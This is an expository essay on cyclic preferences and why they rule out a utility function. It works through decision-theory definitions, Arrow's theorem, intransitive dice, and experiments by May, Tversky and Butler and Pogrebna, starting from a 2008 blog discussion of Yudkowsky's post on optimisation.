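# Cyclic preferences, and why neither people nor natural selection maximise a consistent utility function

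## The claim, and what having a utility function requires

A person has cyclic preferences when she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists and philosophers who study choice usually assume that preferences are not cyclic and that each option can be given a number, with the higher number always going to the option the person prefers. They call this assignment of numbers a utility function, and they describe a rational person as someone who picks the option with the highest number. Biologists often talk about natural selection in a similar way, as if it maximised the reproductive success of organisms. Cyclic preferences cannot be represented by a utility function, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. They are therefore hard to reconcile with describing people, or natural selection, as maximising something.

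In September 2008, a commenter named Lara Foster gave an example of cyclic preferences. If you ask middle-school girls to rank possible boyfriends, she wrote, Billy beats Joey, Joey beats Micky, and Micky beats Billy. She was replying to *Optimization* (Yudkowsky 2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality. Yudkowsky defined an optimisation process as anything, with or without a mind, that steers outcomes towards those ranked high in some preference ordering, and he counted human intelligence and natural selection as examples. He measured the power of such a process by how improbable it would be to do as well by random selection, which also requires an ordering to define "as well". He therefore had to deal with the case where preferences give no consistent ordering.

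His example was biological. Alleles are variant forms of a gene, and he wrote that it is quite possible for allele A to beat allele B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Nobody can interpret the system as optimising while it cycles like this. He allowed one exception, for a system whose "interim states of churning have high terminal utility", meaning that the states it passes through are worth having for their own sake. But someone who enjoys the cycling is ranking whole sequences of states, and those preferences may contain no cycle.

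Foster applied the rule to people. If their preferences are cyclic, as she thought they often are, then by Yudkowsky's own standard they are not optimising either. She worried that an AI told to maximise human utility, with only human behaviour to infer it from, would be looking for something that might not exist. Another commenter, Silas, pointed out that Yudkowsky had already granted the premise. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, posted that June during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had written, "Neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions". He added that calling them optimisation processes was therefore an approximation, meant to describe the sort of work they do without claiming that they do it perfectly.

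That last remark conflates two ways of falling short of an optimum. Yudkowsky's example of an optimised object in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target, because only a minute fraction of the ways of arranging its atoms would give a working car. They knew which cars were better and stopped short of the best, whereas a girl with the boyfriend cycle has no best among those three boys to stop short of. "Approximation" is a natural word for the designers' shortfall but a rather strained one for hers. It is more reasonable if the cycle is local. If she cycles among Billy, Joey and Micky but prefers any of them to a fourth boy, the cycle doesn't weaken the prediction that she will avoid the fourth.

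It is unclear whether Foster had a real cycle. John Maxwell, another reader, asked her for a solid example, and she described a man who lives as a bohemian, comes to want security, takes a tiring job to get it, finds security dull and wants his old life back. Nick Tarleton doubted that this was a real case, because the man makes these judgements at different times and in different circumstances. Another commenter compared the man to a prisoner whose jailer comes every few hours, offering a choice of food, water or a good book. The prisoner chooses differently on each visit because he has just eaten or drunk, and nobody would call him inconsistent.

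These are good objections to the bohemian example, but they don't apply to the boyfriends example, provided that the girls are comparing the same three boys on the same afternoon. However, Foster offered no data on the boyfriends, and when Silas asked why such a cycle would arise, she did not explain. Her conclusion requires a single girl to have cyclic preferences, but her wording could also describe a cycle that appears when the votes of a whole class are added up. That can happen even if every girl has a consistent ranking, so it would show nothing about how any one girl evaluates the boys.

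### What a cycle rules out

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, which one a person prefers or whether she is indifferent between them. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary, in which $x \succ y$ means that she prefers $x$ to $y$, and $x \succeq y$ means that she likes $x$ at least as much as $y$.

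- Preferences are complete if, for every pair, $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$ or both. Every comparison has a verdict, even if the verdict is a tie.
- They are transitive if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$ together imply $x \succeq z$.
- A preference cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as $A \succ B$, $B \succ C$, $C \succ A$.
- A utility function $u$ assigns one number to each option so that $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when $x \succeq y$. It follows that $u(x) > u(y)$ exactly when $x \succ y$.

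Now suppose that someone with the cycle had a utility function. Then:

1. $u(A) > u(B)$, because she prefers A to B.
2. $u(B) > u(C)$ and $u(C) > u(A)$, for the same reason.
3. Putting these together, $u(A) > u(A)$, which is true of no number.

The argument holds whatever the numbers measure, whether happiness, money or expected offspring, and no choice of scale avoids it. The cycle can be any length, and some of its links can be ties, as long as at least one is a strict preference. Strictly speaking, a person whose preferences contain such a cycle has no utility function, rather than an inconsistent one, because consistency is a property of preferences.

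Conversely, if preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function always exists. One such function gives each option a score equal to the number of options, itself included, that the person likes no better than it. If she likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, then by transitivity she likes $x$ at least as much as everything that counts towards $y$'s score, so $x$ scores at least as high as $y$. If she strictly prefers $x$, it scores higher, because $x$ counts towards its own score and not towards $y$'s.

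Suppose a girl prefers Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky and Billy to Micky. If each boy gets one point for himself and one for every boy he beats, Billy scores 3, Joey 2 and Micky 1. If she instead prefers Micky to Billy, her preferences form a cycle and all three boys tie on 2, even though she has a definite preference in every pair.

When preferences over a finite set are complete, only cycles can prevent a utility function from representing them. If someone's preferences are complete but not transitive, then for some options $x$, $y$ and $z$, she likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and $y$ at least as much as $z$, but does not like $x$ at least as much as $z$. Because her preferences are complete, she must then prefer $z$ to $x$, which creates a cycle.

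The restriction to finite sets matters more in mathematics than in everyday choices. A person whose preferences are complete and transitive can lack a utility function, but only when she has infinitely many options. Suppose she is choosing among bundles of two goods, gives absolute priority to the first, and considers the second only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but if the goods can come in any quantity, no ordinary utility function represents them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits this result to the economist Gérard Debreu. Each quantity of the first good would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the bundles that differ only in the second. These stretches cannot overlap, and the line has room for fewer separate stretches than there are quantities.

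### What the numbers mean

Only the order of the scores 3, 2 and 1 matters. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same preferences, because Billy still comes first and Micky last. As Benavoli and Azzimonti note, any transformation that keeps the order will do, so the size of the gap between two scores means nothing. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* makes the same point with the example of a person who can't say how many units of happiness a banana would give her, but can say whether she would prefer it to an apple. Enough of these comparisons, if they are complete and transitive, yield a numerical measure of her tastes, but one without a meaningful zero or unit.

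A ranking is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. The girl with the orderly ranking might have to choose between Joey for certain and a coin toss between Billy and Micky. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 2 on average, the same as Joey. With scores of 100, 2 and 1, it is worth 50.5, far more than Joey. Both sets of scores fit her ranking, so the ranking does not settle which set is right.

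Expected utility theory starts from a person's preferences among gambles. These must be complete and transitive, but they must also meet further conditions. The main one is that if she prefers one gamble to another, she should still prefer it when the same chance of the same third prospect is mixed into both. Another, continuity, rules out any outcome being infinitely better than another. If her preferences meet all these conditions, outcomes can be assigned numbers whose probability-weighted averages rank the gambles as she does. These numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

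In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky draws this distinction by saying that a preference ranking is enough until someone wants to judge a mind's wisdom under uncertainty, which requires a utility function. Benavoli and Azzimonti use "utility function" more loosely, for any set of numbers that reproduces the ranking. The boyfriend cycle rules out a utility function in both senses, because a cycle among sure outcomes can't be ranked consistently, and a sure outcome is a gamble with one possible result.

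### Gaps and menus

People can fail to have a utility function without going in circles, and it is easy to mistake such failures for cycles.

One reason a person may lack a utility function is that her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has job offers in Lima and Oslo and cannot say which she prefers. The Oslo employer then adds a small bonus, and she still cannot say. If she had been indifferent before, the bonus would have made her prefer Oslo. Assigning each job a single number cannot represent her preferences, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An observer who sees only which options she finds acceptable may not be able to tell incomplete preferences from indifference.

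Gaps in preferences are common and mostly harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, people often neither have nor need complete preferences in everyday life; someone choosing one of five objects who already has a clear favourite has no reason to rank the other four. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require completeness at all, according to the same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, instead require that a person could fill in her gaps without breaking the other rules, especially transitivity. The woman with the job offers can make up her mind either way and end up with a utility function. The girl with the boyfriend cycle has no gap to fill, so to get a utility function she would have to give up a preference she already holds.

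The other source of failure is that a person's choice between two options can depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake, but otherwise likes as much cake as possible. Offered two slices, he takes the smaller. Offered a small, a large and a huge slice, he takes the large one. His choices between pairs contain no cycle, since he takes small over large, large over huge, and small over huge. But a utility function fitted to those choices would rank the small slice highest, and so would wrongly predict that he takes it when offered all three.

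He chooses the large slice when the small and huge ones are also available, but not when the small one is the only alternative. This breaks what decision theorists call the Chernoff condition. As Benavoli and Azzimonti state it, an option chosen from a set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. So even a thorough check for cycles in pairwise choices will not catch everything that rules out a utility function.

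A defender of the guest's consistency will say that "the large slice" is a different option when a bigger slice lies beside it than when taking it would be greedy. On that description, he has a utility function that covers manners as well as cake. Some theorists have dismissed counterexamples to choice conditions on related grounds, arguing that the conditions were only ever intended for menus that leave the chooser's information about each option's desirability unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this reply, because it is hard to say which menus those are without relying on conditions of the very kind in dispute. Redescribing the options works well enough for the guest, whose reason is easy to state in advance. Used without restriction, it would excuse anyone's choices, including the girl's, because "Billy when the alternative is Joey" could always count as a different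 option from "Billy when the alternative is Micky".

### Describing a maximum and computing one

Hanson raised the general form of this problem in the first comment under Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that without some limit on which preferences an observer may attribute, any behaviour can be described as optimising some set of preferences, though this did not seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences is worthwhile when it lets the observer predict outcomes, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. He thought it tends to work because most things worth describing as optimisers have preferences that stay stable long enough to be observed repeatedly.

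This is a claim about description, separate from the claim that something inside the system works out a maximum, though people who talk about maximising often confuse the two. An onlooker can use the recipe for scores to compute 3, 2 and 1 from the girl's choices, but that doesn't show whether she has any such numbers in her head. She might have a feeling about each boy, or a memorised answer for each pair. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, the usual position is that rational people act as if they maximise expected utility, but need not do so explicitly or even have the concept. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Chris Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg go further and argue that theorems of this type, which derive beliefs and utilities from preferences, cannot establish what an agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities are.

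The slide is tempting with people because they deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, not the choice itself. Some still defend the older view, revealed preference theory, on which preferences are only patterns in choice. Recent defenders, according to the same encyclopedia, include Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh, at least for empirical economics. Natural selection allows only one reading. Some variants leave more copies than others, but no part of the process compares them, so "selection maximises" can only be a description, to be judged by how well it fits.

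A person can have a utility function without doing any calculation. She can also calculate carefully every time she compares two options and still produce a cycle, if what she calculates depends on which two options she is comparing. A cycle therefore does not show that she is careless.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that it is useful to think of a process as optimising when it is easier to predict from its goals than from its internal state. His example was the IBM chess computer Deep Blue, whose opponent can be fairly sure it will win without being able to foresee its moves. With cyclic preferences, the individual choices are easier to predict than the outcome. Anyone who knows the girl's three preferences can predict every choice she makes between two boys. But if she starts with Billy and may swap whenever she likes another boy better, she goes from Billy to Micky, from Micky to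 Joey and from Joey back to Billy, and where she ends up depends on when the swapping stops.

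## Cycles from comparing partners quality by quality

Foster never explained why a girl would prefer Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky and Micky to Billy. She may be comparing the boys quality by quality. Suppose she cares about kindness, looks and humour, and scores each boy from 1 to 3 on each quality.

| | Kindness | Looks | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Joey | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Micky | 1 | 3 | 2 |

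When she chooses between two boys, she picks the one who is better on more qualities. Billy is kinder and better looking than Joey, so she prefers Billy to Joey. Joey is kinder and funnier than Micky, so she prefers Joey to Micky. But Micky is better looking and funnier than Billy, so she prefers Micky to Billy. Her preferences form a cycle even though she has not made a mistake or changed her mind.

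If she adds up the scores instead, each boy gets 6 and she is indifferent among all three. Billy is one point ahead of Joey on kindness and one point ahead on looks, but two points behind on humour. These differences cancel out in the totals. Counting wins ignores their size, so Billy beats Joey by two qualities to one. In each of the other two pairs, the winner is also ahead by one point on two qualities and behind by two points on the third.

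Both methods are cases of one formula. Let $x_i$ be boy $x$'s score on quality $i$, and let $f$ turn a difference in scores into a strength of preference, with $f(-d) = -f(d)$. Her overall strength of preference for $x$ over $y$ is then

$$v(x,y) = \sum_i f(x_i - y_i),$$

which is positive when she prefers $x$ and negative when she prefers $y$. A function of this kind, which takes two options at a time and changes sign when they swap places, is a pairwise preference function. Unlike a utility function, it can represent a cycle.

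If $f(d) = d$, then $v$ is the difference between two totals, and the totals are a utility function. If $f$ is 1 for any lead and −1 for any deficit, $v$ counts wins minus losses. Then $v(\text{Billy}, \text{Joey}) = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and the other two steps of the cycle also come to 1. If large differences count more than in proportion to their size, the cycle reverses. With $f(d) = d^3$, $v(\text{Billy}, \text{Joey}) = 1 + 1 - 8 = -6$, so she prefers Joey to Billy, Micky to Joey and Billy to Micky.

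Psychologists call this an additive difference model. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, cite a proof by the psychologist Amos Tversky that such a rule leads to intransitive choices when $f$ is not linear. With three or more finely graded qualities, the rule therefore avoids cycles for every possible set of options only if $f$ is linear, which amounts to adding up each option's scores.

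Preferences can still cycle when an option has to win on nearly every quality to count as better. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone comparing two options on twelve equally important qualities, who would find it very tempting to prefer the one that ranks higher on eleven. Suppose there are twelve options, numbered by their rank on the first quality, and that for each further quality the top option moves to the bottom of the ranking. Each option then ranks above the next one on eleven of the twelve qualities, and the twelfth ranks above the first on eleven as well.

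Incomplete information can also produce cycles. In another of Bar-Hillel and Margalit's examples, a judge awards a scholarship on the basis of school grades, but has each pupil's grades in only two of three subjects. X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. If the judge relies mainly on the subject that the two pupils share, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, although every pupil has one A and one B. Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people gave extra weight to shared dimensions. A girl who has seen Billy and Joey play football, but knows Micky only from class, is in a similar position to the judge.

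### One girl or a whole class

The columns of the boyfriend table can also represent three girls instead of three qualities. The first girl ranks the boys Billy, Joey, Micky, the second ranks them Micky, Billy, Joey, and the third ranks them Joey, Micky, Billy. Each girl has a consistent ranking, and therefore a utility function. But if they vote on each pair, Billy beats Joey, Joey beats Micky, and Micky beats Billy, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

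Foster's wording could describe a cycle in one girl's preferences or a cycle in the preferences of the class as a whole, but only the first would support her conclusion. If only the class has a cycle, someone who wanted to satisfy the girls would know what each of them wanted and would face the old problem of weighing one person's wishes against another's. Few people think this problem makes voters irrational. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that theorists do not usually call majority rule irrational either, even though it can produce cycles.

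Group totals cannot show how many people have cyclic preferences. Suppose a survey finds that two thirds of a class prefer Billy to Joey, two thirds prefer Joey to Micky, and two thirds prefer Micky to Billy. The three consistent girls above would produce these figures, but so would a class with no consistent girls, in which two thirds have Foster's cycle and the rest have the reverse cycle. To tell these classes apart, a researcher has to keep each girl's answers together.

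When several people judge two candidates by several qualities, the majority winner can depend on whether the judgements are counted by person or by quality. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, describes a nominator who asks three advisers to compare two applicants for a professorship on research, teaching and funding. The first adviser thinks A is better on research and funding, the second thinks A is better on research and teaching, and the third thinks B is better on all three. Two of the three advisers therefore favour A overall. But if the nominator counts merit by merit, two advisers favour B on teaching and two favour B on funding, so B wins on two of the three merits. Nurmi concludes that the nominator may have no overall preference between the applicants, which is a gap in preferences rather than a cycle.

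### May's marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that people who judge by numerous criteria can be expected to have circular preferences, so in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect their preferences even approximately. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, he looked for cycles in individuals by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

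| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

This is the boyfriend table with different labels. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Of the 62 students, 17 gave cyclic answers, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as they would if they chose the partner who was better on more qualities. The other 45 gave consistent rankings, 21 of them from the most intelligent partner to the least.

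Those 21 students and the 17 with cycles all preferred A to B and B to C. Together they make 38 of the 62 students, so a majority of the class had both preferences, however the other 24 answered. If at least 15 of those 24 preferred C to A, the majority preferences also formed a cycle. But that can happen even when no individual student has cyclic preferences, so the number relevant to Foster's claim is the 17 students with cycles.

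Three choices between pairs can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. If every student had tossed a coin for each answer, about a quarter of them, 15 or 16, would have cycled, so the total of 17 is unremarkable. But all 17 cycled in the same direction. Coin-tossers would have split about evenly between the two cycles, and the odds against all 17 going the same way are about 65,000 to 1, so the students were not guessing.

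Even so, Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) lists May's experiment among studies that found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then she chooses A over C at least half the time. Tversky pointed out that people often answer differently when asked to make the same choice repeatedly, so he took a person to prefer whichever option she chooses more than half the time. According to Nurmi, May also defined preference by probabilities of choice, and held that only observation could show whether preferences so defined are transitive. But each student in May's experiment gave only one answer per pair, which reveals very little about that student's probabilities.

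A student who always picks A over B and B over C, and picks A over C 55 per cent of the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and has a consistent ranking in Tversky's sense. Yet if she were asked once about each pair, she would give cyclic answers 45 per cent of the time, always in the same direction. In May's study, 38 students preferred A to B and B to C. Of these, 21 chose A over C and 17 chose C over A, which is about the split we would expect if all 38 were like her.

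But it is odd that the students split almost evenly between A and C. If a student values A above B and B above C, then A and C are furthest apart in value, so on the simplest account of error she should find that choice the easiest. The split makes more sense if many students noticed that C was better than A on two of the three qualities. This suggests that they were counting wins, though the evidence comes from a single experiment that Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe as rather informal, with nothing at stake in the answers.

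### Looks against the risk of infection

In a more recent experiment, *Young Adults Make Rational Sexual Decisions*, Hatz, Park, McCarty and colleagues (2020) asked 257 people to choose among hypothetical sexual partners who differed in attractiveness and in the chance of passing on a sexually transmitted infection in a single encounter. Nearly all of the participants chose consistently, in a way that fits a utility function. Their priorities differed, and the researchers could sort them by whether they maximised attractiveness or minimised risk. Their choices were also associated with the sexual risks they reported taking in real life, which makes it less likely that they were treating the task as a puzzle.

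Some of the same participants relied on mental shortcuts that may ignore some of the information when choosing for money, but became consistent when similar choices concerned sex, according to *Safe Sex or Risky Romance?*, a report by the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal. Three of the researchers, Hatz, McCarthy and Davis-Stober, later used the task to study drinking. In the abstract of *Acute alcohol effects on risky sexual decision making*, they report that about 98 per cent of participants in their earlier studies used a rational, compensatory strategy, in which enough of one quality can make up for a lack of another. They also describe the choices as repeated, which deals with the main weakness of May's experiment.

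These results count against the idea that people are generally incoherent about partners. They are much weaker evidence about May's kind of cycle, because the task had only two qualities. With two qualities, either one partner is better on both or each is better on one, so counting wins produces many ties but no cycles of strict preference. Two qualities are enough for cycles if people ignore small differences, as some of Tversky's subjects did when choosing between gambles, so the experiment is a better test of that habit. A closer test of Foster's example would show each participant May's three profiles many times, mixed in with others.

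### Dice that beat one another in a circle

Counting wins also produces cycles among gambles. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described the effect in 1959, and three dice are enough to show it.

- Die A has a 4 on four faces and a 1 on two.
- Die B has a 3 on every face.
- Die C has a 5 on two faces and a 2 on four.

Two people each pick a die and roll it, and the higher number wins. A beats B whenever A shows a 4, which is two thirds of the time. B beats C whenever C shows a 2, also two thirds of the time. C beats A whenever C shows a 5, which is a third of the time. C also wins when it shows a 2 and A shows a 1, which adds two ninths, so C beats A five times in nine. Each die is therefore more likely than not to beat the next in the cycle from A to B to C and back to A.

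All three dice average 3, just as all three boys total 6. A player who is paid the number she rolls in pounds, and who cares only about the average, has no reason to prefer one die to another. But a player who wins a prize for rolling the higher number should choose A against B, B against C and C against A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, use the same numbers for three investment portfolios, compared by a fund manager who will reward the broker whose choice earns more. They argue that a manager who assumed transitivity would compare A with B and B with C, conclude that A is better than C, and lose more often than not. Bar-Hillel and Margalit likewise treat competitive settings as a separate class, because what a person gets from an option depends on the one she turned down.

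According to Butler and Pogrebna, Steinhaus and Trybula also worked out how strong such a cycle can be. With three independent gambles, the smallest of the three winning chances can reach a maximum of $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 62 per cent.

### Cycles for real money

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to look for cycles in the choices of 100 students at the University of Warwick. They gave the students eleven sets of three lotteries. The students chose between the lotteries in each set two at a time, and later made all the same choices again. Each student then played the lottery they had chosen in one randomly drawn question and kept whatever cash it paid, so they had no special reason to choose the lottery more likely to pay more than the other.

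The fourth set produced the most cycles. Every outcome below has a one-in-three chance.

| Lottery | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

In this set, 119 of the 200 triples of answers were cyclic. Indecision over one pair, like that of the imaginary student in May's class, can't explain so many cycles, because a student with an otherwise consistent ranking who was evenly torn would cycle only half the time. Across the ten sets other than the control set, an average of 26.5 per cent of answers were cyclic, compared with 6 per cent in the control set. Every student cycled at least once.

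Some of those cycles were surely mistakes, so Butler and Pogrebna also looked at the cases in which a student gave the same three answers both times. There were 366 of these out of a possible 1,000, and in 117 of them the answers formed a cycle. More consistent students also cycled more often than less consistent ones, the opposite of what one would expect if carelessness caused the cycles.

Choices also changed when all three lotteries were on offer. In the fourth set, students picked the risky Z over the certain £10 in 129 of 200 choices. When they had to rank all three lotteries, they placed Z above the £10 in only 32 of those 129 cases. Like the guest choosing cake, they chose differently depending on what else was available, so a single value for each lottery would not have predicted their choices.

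Butler and Pogrebna also pooled the students' choices and showed that in several sets the pooled choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), the psychologist Michael Birnbaum objects that this can happen even when every individual is consistent. His example is a version of Condorcet's paradox in which a third of the participants hold each of three rankings. He also shows that pooled choices can look perfectly orderly when two thirds of the participants have cycles. His objection does not apply to the 117 repeated cycles, which came from individual students.

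Birnbaum refitted the data with a model that assumes each student has fixed preferences but sometimes makes errors. The model estimates the error rate for each pair from how often students switched their answers. He found convincing evidence of real cycles in three of the eleven sets. He estimated that 51 per cent of students had a truly cyclic pattern in the fourth set, and 34 and 38 per cent in the other two. The average across all eleven sets was 18 per cent. The model fitted the fourth set badly, so the 51 per cent is less reliable than the observation that 26 students gave the same cycle twice.

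His other finding matters more for the boyfriend table. Someone who backs the likelier winner should choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but the cycles in those three sets ran the other way. In the fourth set, no student gave the predicted pattern both times, and all 26 who repeated a cycle chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Butler and Pogrebna had noticed this direction too. Across their ten sets, reverse cycles made up 19 percentage points of the average and likelier-winner cycles 7. They thought this was probably due to the order of the lotteries' average payouts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some people have cyclic preferences over gambles, but poor evidence that they get them by counting wins. Birnbaum notes that a theory based on regret predicts the direction he found.

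### What Arrow's theorem says about qualities

Counting wins is only one way to combine several rankings into one, and a girl who noticed her cycle might look for a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, state the conditions exactly. With qualities in place of voters, they become:

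- **Unrestricted domain.** The method gives a verdict on every pair of boys, however the qualities happen to rank them.
- **Unanimity.** If Billy ranks above Joey on every quality, she prefers Billy.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Her preference between Billy and Joey depends only on how each quality ranks those two, and not on Micky.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single quality whose ranking always prevails.
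- **Transitivity.** The overall preferences never form a cycle.

With at least three boys and at least two qualities, no method meets all five conditions. Counting wins meets the first four, so it must fail the fifth. Livson and Prokopenko prove the stronger result that, for any method that meets the first four, some combination of rankings produces a cycle that includes every boy. No boy is then left outside the cycle whom she likes better or worse than all the others.

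The theorem establishes that such a combination exists, but not how likely a girl is to meet one. If three boys were ranked independently and at random on each of three qualities, there would be 216 equally likely combinations, and counting wins would produce a cycle in 12 of them, or one in eighteen. Cycles occur only when the rankings differ in a particular way. If the kinder boys are always the funnier ones, kindness and humour outnumber looks in every comparison, so her preferences follow their shared ranking.

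Adding up scores never produces a cycle, so it must break one of the other conditions, and which one depends on what the numbers mean. If the 3, 2 and 1 in the table are only ranks, with 3 for the top, Billy and Joey tie on 6 points each. Without Micky, ranking the other two with 2 for first and 1 for second gives Billy 5 points and Joey 4. Whether she prefers Billy to Joey therefore depends on whether Micky is an option, which the third condition forbids.

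If the numbers instead measure how kind, good looking and funny each boy is, Micky's presence makes no difference. But then she is using more information than the rankings contain, and Arrow's conditions allow her to use only the rankings. If Billy's kindness rose from 3 to 5, he would still rank first on kindness, second on looks and third on humour, but his total would rise from 6 to 8 and he would become her favourite. The theorem doesn't apply to her if she can say how much kindness makes up for a given lack of humour.

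She may also think that some qualities matter more than others. If she weights the scores before adding them, she can never have a cycle, because each boy still ends up with a single number. Doubling the weight on kindness, for example, gives Billy 9, Joey 8 and Micky 7. If she weights the wins instead, the cycle can survive. Let kindness, looks and humour have weights $k$, $l$ and $h$, all positive. Then:

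1. She prefers Billy to Joey if $k + l > h$.
2. She prefers Joey to Micky if $k + h > l$.
3. She prefers Micky to Billy if $l + h > k$.

All three hold whenever each quality has less than half of the total weight. Weights of 45, 30 and 25 per cent give the same cycle as equal weights. If kindness has exactly half, Micky and Billy tie, but she still prefers Billy to Joey and Joey to Micky, so she has no consistent ranking. The cycle disappears only when one quality has more than half of the weight. That quality is then a dictator in Arrow's sense, because it decides every comparison in which the boys differ on it, and the other two qualities only break ties.

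The 21 students who ranked May's partners by intelligence may have done this, or they may have traded the qualities off and happened to reach the same order. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think people can make such trade-offs, and are more inclined to when they realise they are in a cycle and want to get out of it. If so, most of the remaining cycles should come from people who have not noticed them or can't say how much of one quality is worth how much of another.

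## Cycles from ignoring small differences and from regret

Someone who ignores small differences can have cyclic preferences even when the options differ in only two qualities. Tversky showed this with an employer who scores job applicants on intelligence and experience, in multiples of some amount $e$.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2e | 6e |
| y | 3e | 4e |
| z | 4e | 2e |

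The employer cares far more about intelligence than experience, but she knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. So she picks the brighter of two applicants only if their scores differ by more than $e$. Otherwise she treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one.

1. Between x and y, the gap in intelligence is only $e$, so she goes by experience and prefers x.
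2. Between y and z, the gap is again $e$, so she goes by experience and prefers y.
3. Between x and z, the gap is $2e$, so she goes by intelligence and prefers z.

Her preferences form a cycle because "equally bright" is not transitive when it means "within $e$ of each other". She treats x and y as equally bright, and y and z too, but the two gaps she ignores add up to one that she doesn't ignore. If her threshold were zero, she would give strict priority to intelligence and have a consistent ranking.

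Tversky called this threshold rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the second quality matters only when the first leaves a tie, just as the second letter matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match. A semiorder is an ordering that treats differences below some threshold as ties.

He suspected that people use similar rules outside the laboratory. Suppose a man intends to buy the simplest version of a car for \$2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, which brings the price to \$2,167, and he accepts because the difference seems negligible next to the price of a car. For the same reason he accepts a radio for \$47, power brakes for \$64 and so on, until the price reaches \$2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car, because he isn't willing to pay \$504 for all the extras together.

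### Gambles and college applicants

Tversky thought that earlier experiments had failed to find cycles partly because the researchers had no theory of where to look. He designed his own experiments so that anyone who used the threshold rule would reveal it. In the first experiment, students chose between these gambles, two at a time.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
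| 1 | 7/24 | \$5.00 | \$1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | \$4.75 | \$1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | \$4.50 | \$1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | \$4.25 | \$1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | \$4.00 | \$1.83 |

Each card showed one gamble, with the prize in figures and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles looked much alike, so Tversky expected some students to ignore the difference in chance and choose the larger prize. He expected the same students to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart in the table.

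Tversky began with a pretest of 18 Harvard undergraduates. To continue, a student had to prefer the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, but prefer gamble 5 to gamble 1. The eight who qualified came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair 20 times in all. He mixed in other gambles to make it harder for them to remember their earlier answers, and paid them by letting them play one of the gambles they had chosen.

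One student chose gamble 1 over gamble 2 in 75 per cent of trials, 2 over 3 in 85 per cent, 3 over 4 in 80 per cent and 4 over 5 in 85 per cent. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore requires this student to choose 1 over 5 at least half the time, but the student did so in only 15 per cent of trials. Six of the eight students violated the condition, five of them significantly at the .05 level. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random answers would have produced violations in both directions. The same kind of test rejected the threshold rule for only one student. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) reports that Iverson and Falmagne later reanalysed the data and argued that transitive preferences plus noise could explain them.

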